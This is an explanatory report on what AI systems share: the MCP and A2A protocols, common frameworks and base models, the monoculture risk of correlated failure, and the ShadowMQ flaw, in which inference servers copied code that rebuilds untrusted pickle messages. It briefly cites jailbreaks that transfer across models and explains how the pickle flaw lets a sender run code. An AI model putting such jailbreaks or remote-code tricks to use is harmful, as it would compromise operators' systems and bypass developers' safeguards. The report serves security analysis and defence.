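# Shared standards, code and base models among AI systems: what they do for coordination and what they put at risk

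## What AI systems can have in common

AI systems from different developers often have parts in common, even when they do different jobs. Two companies may run their assistants on the same trained model, or on different models that exchange data with other programs under the same published rules. Engineers share parts because new ones are expensive to build and because common parts make systems easier to connect. However, a defect in a shared part is present in every system that contains it. Both the benefit to coordination and the risk of simultaneous failure depend a good deal on which part is shared.

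Most of these systems contain a language model, a program that takes text as input and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. Developers set these through training, in which the program predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. This training is expensive, so developers seldom repeat it for each new use. Instead, they take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on narrower material or adapt it in some other way. A great many systems can share the same base model.

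An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input. By this definition, a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions is not. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent hands parts of a job to several others. Most firms therefore have yet to plan coordination between their agents, although the shared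 parts are already in place.

### Four layers

The outermost layer two systems can share is an interface standard, a set of published rules for the form and order of messages. Systems that work entirely differently inside can follow the same standard. The idea is much older than language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces it to work such as the actor model of 1973, in which each program is a sealed unit that can only react to messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), now in wide use, connects agents from many developers to databases, calendars and other tools. A similar standard, A2A (Agent2Agent), connects agents to each other.

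AI systems can also share code, the software that runs the model and turns its output into actions. Two agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, use the same program to manage the loop of planning and acting, even if one calls a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI. Such frameworks rely on more general tools, including the inference server, which loads a trained model and answers requests to it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) lists the programming library PyTorch among the things that machine-learning researchers habitually share, along with datasets, models and the tests they use to compare models.

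AI systems can share a base model, so that their learned parameters have a common origin. For example, a model Nvidia released as Nemotron Nano and one released by the Chinese company DeepSeek both started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The two models differ because each company trained Llama further in its own way.

Training lineage is a looser connection than a shared base model. Two models share a lineage when their training data overlap or when a developer trains one on the other's output, even if their parameters have nothing in common. In January 2025, DeepSeek produced about 800,000 training examples, largely with its model R1, and used them to train several smaller models. These share R1 as a teacher, although some are built on models from Meta's Llama family and others on models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

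AI systems often share several layers, and sharing one can mean sharing another. Models built on the same base model, for example, also share the data used to train it. If two agents make the same odd mistake, the cause may therefore be a shared framework, base model or body of training text, and no one can tell which from the mistake alone.

### What a common interface saves

The benefit of sharing is easiest to see with standards, which reduce the amount of code needed to connect systems. Suppose a company has 20 agents and 50 services (a calendar, a payments system and so on), each with its own message format. Connecting one agent to one service requires an adapter, which is code that translates between the two formats. Connecting every agent to every service therefore takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 adapters. If they all follow one standard, each agent and each service needs only one implementation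 of it, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70.

Connecting each of *n* agents to each of *m* services takes *n* × *m* adapters without the standard and *n* + *m* implementations with it, so the saving grows as both numbers grow. A fifty-first service requires 20 more adapters without the standard and one more implementation with it. The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, because few companies need every agent to reach every service. A company with a single agent gains nothing by this count, because it needs 50 adapters without the standard and 51 implementations with it.

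A mistake in the rules of the standard goes into all 70 implementations if their programmers follow the rules faithfully, whereas a mistake in one adapter breaks only one connection out of a thousand.

### Messages that arrive and actions that fit

The 70 implementations provide interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages and use what they receive. Coordination, by contrast, means choosing actions that fit together. Sometimes that requires everyone to take the same action, such as driving on the left, and sometimes it requires different ones.

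Suppose two delivery agents each control one van and have two addresses to serve between them. Each agent sends the other a valid message with its van's position, the open orders and the time, and both messages arrive. Each agent then sends its van to the more urgent address, so both vans go to the same address and neither goes to the other.

An extra message in which one agent claims an address would often work, and a standard could provide a field for it. But both agents may claim the same address at the same moment, and then they need a rule for ties. Such a rule concerns who does what, and the vans could have exchanged well-formed messages without having one.

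Still, a stricter interface does prevent coordination failures caused by missing information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that sends a travel request to a booking agent as free text. The request omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the wrong one and buys the ticket. With a form that had a field for the airport, the booking agent would see the blank and ask. A form helps less when both sides fill in a field correctly but mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues note that "deadline" can mean different things in two organisations; it might be the day of dispatch for one company's agent and the day of arrival for the other's.

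*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple coordination game in which one player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also withdraw for a point or less. The light always works, but the players haven't agreed what it means. If Bob guesses on a signal that could equally mean either animal, the pair's expected score is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0 points. Removing the wall gives them a certain 10 − 5 = 5.

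In one recorded failure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini's written reasoning acknowledged that the choice of code was arbitrary, then settled on "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2's reasoning described "on" for dog as the natural convention. Scores across pairs of different models fell well below the safe 5. Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short common text of general principles of coordination, and the pairs consistently chose to remove the wall. The shared text solved the problem by leading Alice to stop relying on the light, not by giving the light a meaning.

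*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination on tasks closer to paid work than the one-bulb game. Two coding agents were each given a different feature to add to the same open-source software. They worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone.

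Another comparison by Khatua and colleagues better shows the difference between interoperability and coordination. When they switched off the messaging tool, the pairs' success rate showed no statistically significant change. Messaging did reduce clashes in which both agents edited the same lines, especially when an agent announced a plan in its first turn. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of those runs, against 51.5% of the others. But agents that had divided up the lines correctly could still write code that did not work together. In one case, they never discussed the values that their two pieces of code should use. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to one agent carrying on as if the other's work did not exist, even though the other had clearly stated what it was doing.

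These effects may not stay this large. The models date from late 2025, and neither agent could see the other's copy of the code, a handicap that a shared workspace would remove. The kind of error seems likely to persist in later models, because a better communication channel doesn't help an agent that receives a plan and fails to take it into account.

### Monoculture

A common interface lets agents exchange messages but leaves their choice of actions open. A common model might do more for coordination, since two agents with the same model may tend to choose in the same way. It would also give them the same weaknesses. This risk is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on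 the same algorithm. Using a model of two firms hiring from one pool of applicants, they argue that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease.

The two descendants of Llama 3.1 would not count under that definition, because they are different models. Bommasani and colleagues widen it to include systems built in similar ways, for instance with the same training data or base model. They also propose the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that if deployed systems share components, the same people will more often get a bad outcome from all of them. An applicant wrongly rejected by one company's software would then be more likely to be rejected everywhere else.

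Suppose two systems check invoices for fraud, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same fraudulent invoice 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If the second system is an exact copy of the first and always gives the same answer, both will miss it 10% of the time, so the second check adds nothing. Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. For systems that have a common part but different histories, the rate might be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

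The wider definition covers nearly everything, which is a drawback. Most AI developers use a handful of the same libraries, so most of the field would be a monoculture to some degree, and the hypothesis as stated doesn't weight any component more heavily than another. Distinguishing the four layers helps because sharing different layers can cause different failures. A shared inference server probably wouldn't make two different models reject the same applicant, but it could well take both down on the same afternoon. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause stops several systems at once. Overlapping training data would be expected to leave both systems running but wrong about the same people. For agents, Reid and colleagues count a shared prompt (the standing instructions an operator writes for a model) as a source of monoculture, along with a shared base model and shared training,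 and the prompt is by far the easiest of these to change.

Anwar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that many deployed agents contain similar or identical learned components because large-scale training is so expensive. They suggest that this similarity could be used to help agents cooperate, but that it may also make them fail together, in both their abilities and their safety. The work they cite on cooperation is mainly theoretical, while for joint failure they cite experiments in which the same jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, worked on several different models. Those experiments show that many models can share a weakness. They are weaker evidence that a shared base is the reason, because the attacks also worked across models from different developers,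 where the common element would have to be training data, training methods or something more general about how such models work.

The obvious protection against joint failure is to make the agents more different from one another, but if similarity helps agents cooperate, this would also make cooperation harder. It is also unclear how much difference would be enough. Anwar and colleagues ask whether prompting each agent with its own personality or set of ethical principles would suffice, and they leave the question open. Either kind of prompt would leave the base model unchanged.

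## Two protocols for connecting agents: MCP and A2A

MCP is the standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A is the standard for connecting agents to each other. A single job can use both. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable release, in March 2026, and MCP's maintainers published a major redesign on 28 July 2026.

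### How MCP connects a model to its tools

An MCP connection involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant, and it keeps the conversation with the model. A server offers something the model can use, such as a database or a calendar. Inside the host, each client handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

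This arrangement limits what each server can see. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. A calendar server would learn a meeting's new time but not why the user moved it, and it could not see into the database server. If one server needs something from another, the host has to pass it on.

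To use a tool, the client sends a request with the tool's name and inputs. The release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project shows a call to a search tool with the single input "otters". Before the July version, the client and server had to exchange setup messages and open a session, and later requests depended on that session. Now every request carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, so if a service runs on many machines, any of them can answer. If a server needs to keep track of something between calls, it gives the model an identifier, which the model includes in the next call.

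When a server needs an answer from the user in the middle of a job, it replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a command that would delete data.

### How A2A hands over a task

A2A connects an agent to another agent, which may work on a job for hours, ask questions or turn it down. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects. The Agent Card is a file that an agent's operator publishes at a fixed address on its website. It lists the agent's skills, the address for requests, the versions of A2A it supports and how callers must identify themselves. A task is a piece of work with its own identifier. The agents discuss the task in messages, and any output comes back as an artifact, such as a document or a list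 of prices.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents should put results in artifacts rather than messages, because an agent need not store every message and a client that loses its connection may miss some. An artifact is attached to the task, which the client can fetch again later.

A task is always in one of nine states. A new task is *submitted* and then *working*. It can pause as *input required* or *authorization required* until the client supplies what is needed. It can end as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*, which means the agent declined the job. A task whose condition is unknown is *unspecified*. A client that sends a message to a task that has ended gets an error.

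### One order through both protocols

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose agent has to place an urgent order for an ingredient. If the ingredient were tomatoes, the exchange would go roughly as follows, with invented details.

| Step | Protocol | From and to | Message, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCP | Restaurant's agent to its inventory server | Call the tool "check stock" with the input "tomatoes" |
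| 2 | MCP | Inventory server to restaurant's agent | 2 kg |
| 3 | A2A | Restaurant's agent to supplier's website | Request for the Agent Card |
| 4 | A2A | Supplier's website to restaurant's agent | Skill: quotes for fresh produce. Address for requests. Version 1.0. Sign-in method |
| 5 | A2A | Restaurant's agent to supplier's agent | "20 kg of plum tomatoes by 5 pm today" |
| 6 | A2A | Supplier's agent to restaurant's agent | Task 71, input required: "No plum tomatoes left. Would vine tomatoes do?" |
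| 7 | A2A | Restaurant's agent to supplier's agent | For task 71: "Yes" |
| 8 | A2A | Supplier's agent to restaurant's agent | Task 71, completed. Artifact: a quote for $60, delivery at 4.30 pm |
| 9 | A2A | Restaurant's agent to supplier's agent | Checkout data for the quote, and proof that the restaurant authorised $60 |

Between steps 5 and 6, the supplier's agent probably checked its own stock, perhaps over MCP, but the restaurant's agent receives only the question. Step 9 begins a new task because task 71 has ended. The two tasks can carry the same context identifier, which marks them as related.

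Step 9 relies on two more standards because A2A has no rules for buying things. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines the format of the checkout data, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines the format of the proof of authorisation. Ordinary A2A messages carry both. The supplier's operator lists support for UCP and AP2 on the Agent Card as extensions, which are optional additions to the A2A standard. An operator can also declare an extension compulsory, which stops clients that don't support it from proceeding.

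Jones and Blount note that an agent could also offer a simple skill as an MCP tool. If the supplier's agent only returned today's price, the restaurant's agent could call it like a database. A2A becomes useful at step 6, when the supplier asks a question and the job has to wait for an answer.

### What the restaurant cannot see

A2A lets agents work together without seeing each other's internals. The restaurant's agent doesn't learn which model the supplier's agent uses, what is in its memory, which tools it called or how it planned the job. Competing companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing how they built them.

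The same privacy makes it harder to guard against shared errors. The Agent Card has fields for details such as the agent's name, provider, version and skills, but none for its base model. A restaurant might get quotes from three suppliers' agents so that one agent's mistake would stand out. But it could not tell from the cards whether all three agents ran on the same model, in which case they might all make that mistake. An operator can name the model in the card's description, but the standard does not require this.

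The card is also the operator's own account of what the agent can do, so a supplier can list same-day delivery as a skill without being able to provide it. Version 1.0 lets operators sign the card cryptographically, and Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents this as a way to verify identity. Jones and Blount describe the guarantee more narrowly, saying that the client can check that nobody has altered the published data. A false claim about same-day delivery would still pass this check, so customers who want to know whether a supplier's claims are true have to check for themselves. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task* describes one arrangement for checking suppliers, a registry in which a new skill or address on a supplier's card needs approval before the customer's software will use it.

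### What the two agents still have to agree on

A2A defines its own terms, such as "task" and "artifact", but not the work they refer to. In step 8, the task is "completed" because the supplier has sent a quote, although no tomatoes have left the warehouse. A restaurant's agent that took "completed" to mean a finished order would stop and wait for a delivery that nobody had arranged. The Linux Foundation's announcement describes A2A as having a "common semantic model". In the same announcement, Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer who supports the project, calls it "the syntactic layer" and wants others to build richer meanings on top. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to A2A's own terms and the second to the work itself, such as supplying tomatoes. UCP defines some of this missing meaning for purchases, but only for agents that support it.

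The protocol also works the same way whatever each side wants. The supplier's agent may have suggested vine tomatoes because they were the nearest match or because the supplier had too many of them, and the message in step 6 would look the same in either case.

A2A also doesn't determine which request comes first. Suppose two restaurants ask for the last crate at the same time. The supplier's agent can open a task for each, and both can be "working", but a task's standard fields don't include a priority. The operator could add one to the task's free-form data, but other agents would have no agreed way to interpret it. The supplier needs its own rule, which neither restaurant can see.

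The same difficulty comes up inside a single company. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Julie Linn Teigland of the consultancy EY describes how a salesperson's update to a customer record may trigger commissions and billing in finance, change the sales forecast, and perhaps involve the personnel department's agents too. Someone has to decide which agent acts first. Teigland points out that a company may be able to see what all its agents are doing and still not control the order in which they act.

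Permissions become difficult to manage when one agent delegates a task to another, which delegates it further. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai gives the example of a task passed between agents over A2A until one of them changes software that customers are using. It should be clear what each agent in the chain may do and on whose behalf, but Zieger says nobody has yet solved this across different vendors' products. He considers this problem more important than orchestration.

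### When two versions of A2A meet

Systems share even the format only if they use the same version or can translate between versions. Version 1.0 of A2A, for example, changed many of the names that agents had used under version 0.3.

| Item | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the agent | `url`, at the top level of the Agent Card | `url`, inside a list named `supportedInterfaces` |
| Sender of a message | `user` or `agent` | `ROLE_USER` or `ROLE_AGENT` |
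| State of a task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| A piece of text | Carries the label `"kind": "text"` | Stands in a field named `text`, without the label |

None of these changes affects what agents can express. A person would recognise the new names at once, but a program written to read `url` from one place won't find it in another.

In *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a developer writing on Google's forum tested whether versions 0.3 and 1.0 of A2A work together. The developer used a simple agent that replies with a greeting, and paired a client for each version with each of three servers: a 0.3 server, a 1.0 server with default settings, and a 1.0 server with a compatibility mode for older clients. Five of the six pairs worked. The 0.3 client failed with the default 1.0 server. It downloaded the Agent Card but looked for the address at the top level, when it was a few lines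 further down, and stopped with an error before composing a message.

A supplier that upgrades its server and changes nothing else could therefore lose every customer whose agent still uses 0.3. The operator can easily fix this by listing both versions on the card and switching on the compatibility mode. But developers using the first 1.0 test release for Java did not have that option. According to the announcement Quarkus published, the release left out support for 0.3 because its developers did not want to carry old patterns into the first proper version of the standard.

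A2A does have a procedure for agreeing on a version. The card lists the versions that an agent supports, in order of preference, and the client takes the first entry it can use and puts that version number in each request. A server must return an error if it doesn't support the requested version, and it must treat a request without a version number as 0.3. The procedure did not help the old client in the test because the list of versions is in the card, which the client couldn't read.

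MCP clients and servers agree on a version without using a card. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the client names its version in the request, and a server that doesn't support it replies with an error listing the versions it does support. The client can then try again with one of those. This works only if an old client can understand the error message, so the maintainers can't freely change the error format.

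### Failures that nobody notices

A mixture of old and new formats can be harder to detect than the mismatch in the test, which produced an error. The documentation of Clix, a software vendor, describes an interface named "V1" that wraps a task in a new structure but keeps the old lower-case names for senders and states. A client written for A2A 1.0 could connect to such a server and send a task, but fail to recognise that the task had finished because it was waiting for `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and the server had sent `completed`. A strict client would reject the reply, while a more tolerant one might keep waiting.

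Other systems have no version in common. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes agents that publish 0.3 cards at the standard address, while Datalite's client accepts only version 1.0. On these descriptions, Datalite's client could not use a Vectara agent, although both companies can correctly say that they support A2A. Datalite has good reason not to switch to an older version, because the A2A specification warns that doing so automatically can silently remove features a client depends on.

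Software libraries reduce this problem, because most developers use one instead of writing the protocol's messages themselves. But the libraries change at different times. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* migration guide reports that the final 1.0 library for JavaScript appeared on 22 July 2026, four months after the maintainers finalized the text of the standard. The project maintains six libraries, so agents written in different programming languages can use different versions of the protocol for months, even if every team upgrades as soon as it can.

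A conformance test, which sends a program a set series of requests and compares the replies with what the standard requires, could catch some of these faults. The A2A project has an integration testing kit, and in April 2026 the Linux Foundation said it planned more testing and a specification for interoperability. A test for version 1.0 would presumably reject Clix's lower-case states. It would not have predicted the failure reported on Google's forum, because the old client may have followed version 0.3 correctly and the new server version 1.0. Finding that incompatibility would require testing the two programs together.

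Two agents that both use A2A 1.0 may still be unable to exchange messages, because the standard allows three methods of carrying them and an agent that offers only one can't serve a client that uses only another. Conformance tests also need consistent rules, and at least one pair of rules in the 1.0 specification conflicts. One passage requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, while another requires it to wait by default until the task has ended or paused. Ghumare takes waiting to be the default and suspects that it causes many of the complaints about agents whose calls time out. A programmer who had read only the first passage might write a client that expects an answer within seconds and gives up on a job that takes twenty minutes.

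### From company projects to a common foundation

Each protocol began inside one company, and competitors had reason to hesitate before building on it because the owner could change the rules. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. In August 2025, IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which served similar purposes, into A2A. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and A2A moved there on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers.

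Both standards have continued to change in ways that break existing software under joint ownership, though joint ownership may have made the changes more predictable. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of the old and new versions, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. Since July 2026, the maintainers have had to announce a removal at least twelve months ahead. For a company whose agents connect to dozens of outside services, this notice could matter more than the details of any one change.

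### How much agents use the protocols

The large numbers in announcements about the two standards don't all measure use. MCP's main software libraries have close to half a billion downloads a month, which certainly shows interest. But the number of users is not the same as the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems may download the same library every time they rebuild a program. More than 150 organisations support A2A. They include cloud companies that have built it into their products, and may include others that have done little more than lend their name. The roughly 25,000 "stars" on A2A's code repository are bookmarks by individual programmers.

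Reports of actual connections are better evidence. The monitoring company Honeycomb, quoted in MCP's release post, says that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. For A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses the protocol between Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. Tencent, it reports, is integrating WeChat in this way so that people can send messages or start calls through an assistant. A2A was designed for this kind of link between different companies. However, the foundation promotes the protocol, and neither its announcement nor the Linux Foundation's gives the number of tasks that agents from different organisations have completed together.

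Users outside the foundation report much less use of A2A than of MCP. Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data told TechTarget that his firm relies heavily on MCP but hardly uses A2A. The firm's clients mostly build agents for a single job, such as collecting documents or making simple calculations. He expects this to change as they automate more processes and begin to combine agents. One consultancy is thin evidence, but its experience matches what Reid and colleagues heard from the firms they consulted.

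There is also reason to expect MCP to spread first. A company with one agent can use MCP as soon as that agent needs a database, but A2A is useful only once there is a second agent whose operator is willing to accept the first agent's requests.

### One standard or several

The main argument for a single standard is that the saving in adapters described earlier depends on everyone choosing the same one. Gary Lerhaupt of Salesforce told TechTarget that he was amazed by how quickly the industry had settled on MCP and A2A instead of creating "15 variants" for the same job. A little over a year after ACP joined A2A, however, Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, still counts at least half a dozen further protocols, including two others called ACP. Forrester analyst David Mooter told her that organisations were in a "land grab".

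Some of that variety is harmless because the protocols do different jobs. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors, and neither MCP nor A2A would gain much by absorbing it. Competition over how agents find one another matters more. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched a protocol named Agentic Resource Discovery, and Cisco had already started a project, AGNTCY, that also covers discovery. Branscombe observes that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. In the restaurant example, a supplier missing from the directory would never receive the message in step 5. A2A fixes the form of the card but does not require a single directory.

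Jones and Blount argue for several narrow standards that connect to each other. They say A2A's core would be harder to implement and slower to improve if it had to contain the rules for every trade. A bank needs different checks from a restaurant, so it makes sense to put each one's checks in a separate extension. But this makes the shared part smaller, so two agents may both fully comply with A2A 1.0 and still be unable to do business because one requires an extension that the other lacks.

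Several complete standards for the same job would offer a different kind of protection. When A2A changed its Agent Card, the change affected everyone who used A2A. If half of the agents had used another protocol, that half would have been unaffected. But even while both protocols worked well, the two halves could have worked together only through translators, additional programs that need updating whenever either protocol changes. For most companies, that seems like a lot of extra work to protect against a mistake in the rules, especially since a compatibility mode and a year's notice remove part of the risk.

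Agora, which researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2024, lets agents work out some of the rules themselves. Two agents with an unusual request can write to each other in ordinary language. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they agree on a written description of a message format, and ordinary code can then handle the exchange without calling a language model each time. Other agents can read the description and write code for the format too. Agents could therefore add a new kind of request without waiting for a committee, which was hardly possible before programs could read instructions written for people.

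Agents using Agora still have to agree on how to send the first message and how to refer to a description. Agora also moves some of the work from programmers to language models, which may interpret the same description differently. A public standard has many users who can find and report such mistakes. But if a restaurant's agent and a supplier's agent invent a format in the morning and use it for an order that afternoon, nobody else will have tested it.

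## One flaw copied across inference servers

A message format that two agents have just invented has no tested code to support it. Developers generally prefer code that others have already run for months, and AI developers reuse much of it, including the code that describes the models themselves.

To run a model, an inference server needs the model's parameters and a model definition, the code that specifies which calculations to perform on the parameters and in what order. Each architecture, or model design, has its own definition. If every server needs its own version of that definition, a developer with a new architecture has to write it several times or wait for the servers' maintainers to do it.

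Transformers, a free library maintained by the company Hugging Face, removes most of this repetition. By April 2025, the widely used inference server vLLM could run model definitions directly from Transformers (vLLM, 2025). SGLang, a rival server, could do the same by June (Hugging Face, *Transformers backend integration in SGLang*, 2025). According to Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library* (2025), a model becomes available in these servers as soon as someone adds it to the library.

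As with adapters, sharing definitions saves work. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* reports that the Transformers library has more than 400 architectures. Writing 400 separately for each of three servers would take 3 × 400 = 1,200 definitions, whereas sharing them takes 400 definitions and a connection to each server. Speed was still a reason for server builders to write their own, but Mellor and Lysandre (2026) report in *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend* that for many architectures the shared definitions now run in vLLM at least as fast as the custom ones.

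Common definitions also make it easier to change servers. Hugging Face's *Transformers as modeling backend* presents this as a way to use different servers for different jobs, but it could also help a company stop using a server that has a security problem.

A mistake in a shared model definition affects every inference server that uses it. Suppose a definition performs two steps in the wrong order, making the model's answers slightly worse. Every server using it would give the same slightly worse answers, so an engineer comparing two servers would find that they matched. If the servers used separately written definitions, their answers would probably differ, showing that at least one definition was wrong. However, one correction to the shared library would fix all the servers.

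### How ShadowMQ came to light

Server builders also copy code files from each other's projects. In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, described a nearly identical flaw in several inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

Running a large model often takes several programs or machines, which constantly send each other data. The sender turns the data into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the original from it. Python, the programming language most AI developers use, has a convenient format for this called pickle. A pickle message can contain instructions for rebuilding the data, which the receiver carries out. This is acceptable when messages come only from trusted programs, but a stranger who can send a message can choose the instructions and so run code on the receiving machine.

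In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building AI applications, accepted network messages that could contain instructions without checking who had sent them. Meta changed the format to JSON, which holds only data. The researchers then searched other servers for the same flaw and found it in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Serve and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve.

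The non-profit MITRE runs CVE, a catalogue that numbers publicly known flaws. Databases such as GCVE and NVD republish its entries. Four of the six servers had a CVE entry for this flaw by the end of November 2025. The table combines those entries with Oligo's account.

| Server | Evidence of copying | Which installations had the flaw | State of the repair in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | None given | Versions before October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle |
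| vLLM | None given | Those using the old engine to split a model across several machines | Old engine off by default, flaw still in it |
| TensorRT-LLM | None given | Versions before 0.18.2 | Check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Max Serve | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | Versions before 25.6 with an experimental feature switched on | A data-only format, msgpack, in place of pickle |
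| SGLang | File marked "Adapted from vLLM" | No CVE entry for this flaw | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | None given | No CVE entry for this flaw | None |

Copying is documented for only some of the affected servers. SGLang copied the flawed code from vLLM, and Max Serve copied it from both. Oligo's account shows only that researchers found the Llama Stack flaw first, although The Hacker News, a security news site, called it the root cause. Programmers at Meta and Nvidia may have made the same mistake independently, because the Python library for ZeroMQ, the messaging software involved, includes a function that receives a pickle message and rebuilds it in one step. Oligo also says, without reporting a test, that AI coding tools tend to reproduce common examples, vulnerable or not. If so, a team that had an AI assistant write its server from scratch could still end up with the same flaw.

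### How serious it was

Oligo calls the flaws critical, but the official entries present them as less serious. GCVE (2024) rates the severity of the Llama Stack flaw at 6.3 out of 10. For TensorRT-LLM, Oligo cites a score of 9.3, while GCVE (2025) lists 8.8 and specifies that an attacker needs local access to the server. The Max Serve flaw exists only when one experimental option is switched on, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025). The vLLM maintainers did not expect many users to have the setup that exposed their flaw.

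Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. These came from all kinds of software, and Oligo claims only that some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the entries for Llama Stack, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM within a day or so of publication and recorded no exploitation of any of them. ShadowMQ gave several servers a common weakness, but there is no evidence that anyone used it to bring them down together.

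Oligo and the vLLM maintainers disagree about whether the vLLM flaw was fixed. Oligo lists it as fixed because the current engine is safe. According to MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine because the change would have been fairly invasive and the engine was off by default. They advised anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. Most users were probably safe, but a company that had switched the old engine back on still had the flaw.

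### Every copy needs its own repair

When a programmer copies a file from one project to another, fixing one version doesn't fix the other. If vLLM repairs its file, someone still has to notice SGLang's version, persuade SGLang's maintainers that it is unsafe, and wait for them to release their own repair.

SGLang shows how long this can take. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, an American group that helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, described two more places where SGLang rebuilt untrusted pickle messages, one of them in the code that generates images and other media. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, the center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported two more flaws of this general kind, with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. In July, its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability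 through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another, also with no patch or reply. By then the maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack, but the unsafe format was still the default.

Oligo doesn't trace these later flaws to vLLM, and some are in parts of SGLang that handle different work. The habit of using pickle between programs seems to have spread within the project as well as between projects. Similarly, a year after Nvidia repaired TensorRT-LLM, MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) listed the same class of flaw in a different component.

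The three companies that repaired their servers used different methods. Switching to JSON or msgpack removes the instructions from the message. Nvidia's key check blocks untrusted senders, but if the receiver still rebuilds whatever a trusted sender supplies, an attacker who takes over one trusted machine may be able to reach the next. Separate repairs can therefore leave servers with different levels of protection, and users have to find out which level theirs has.

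### A shared dependency

Developers can avoid much of this work by using a shared dependency, a library kept in one place that each program loads by name. Transformers and the official MCP libraries are examples. Maintainers can fix a mistake in such a library once and publish the fix as a new version.

Llama Stack is a package that other developers install. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025) described a second flaw in it, unrelated to pickle. A function accepted values without checking them, which could have let an attacker run code. Version 0.2.20 repaired it. Nobody had to search rival projects for copies or negotiate with their maintainers, as Oligo did with ShadowMQ, but each user still had to install the new version. Many developers set their dependencies to specific versions so that nothing changes unexpectedly, and they receive a security repair only when they change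 the version number.

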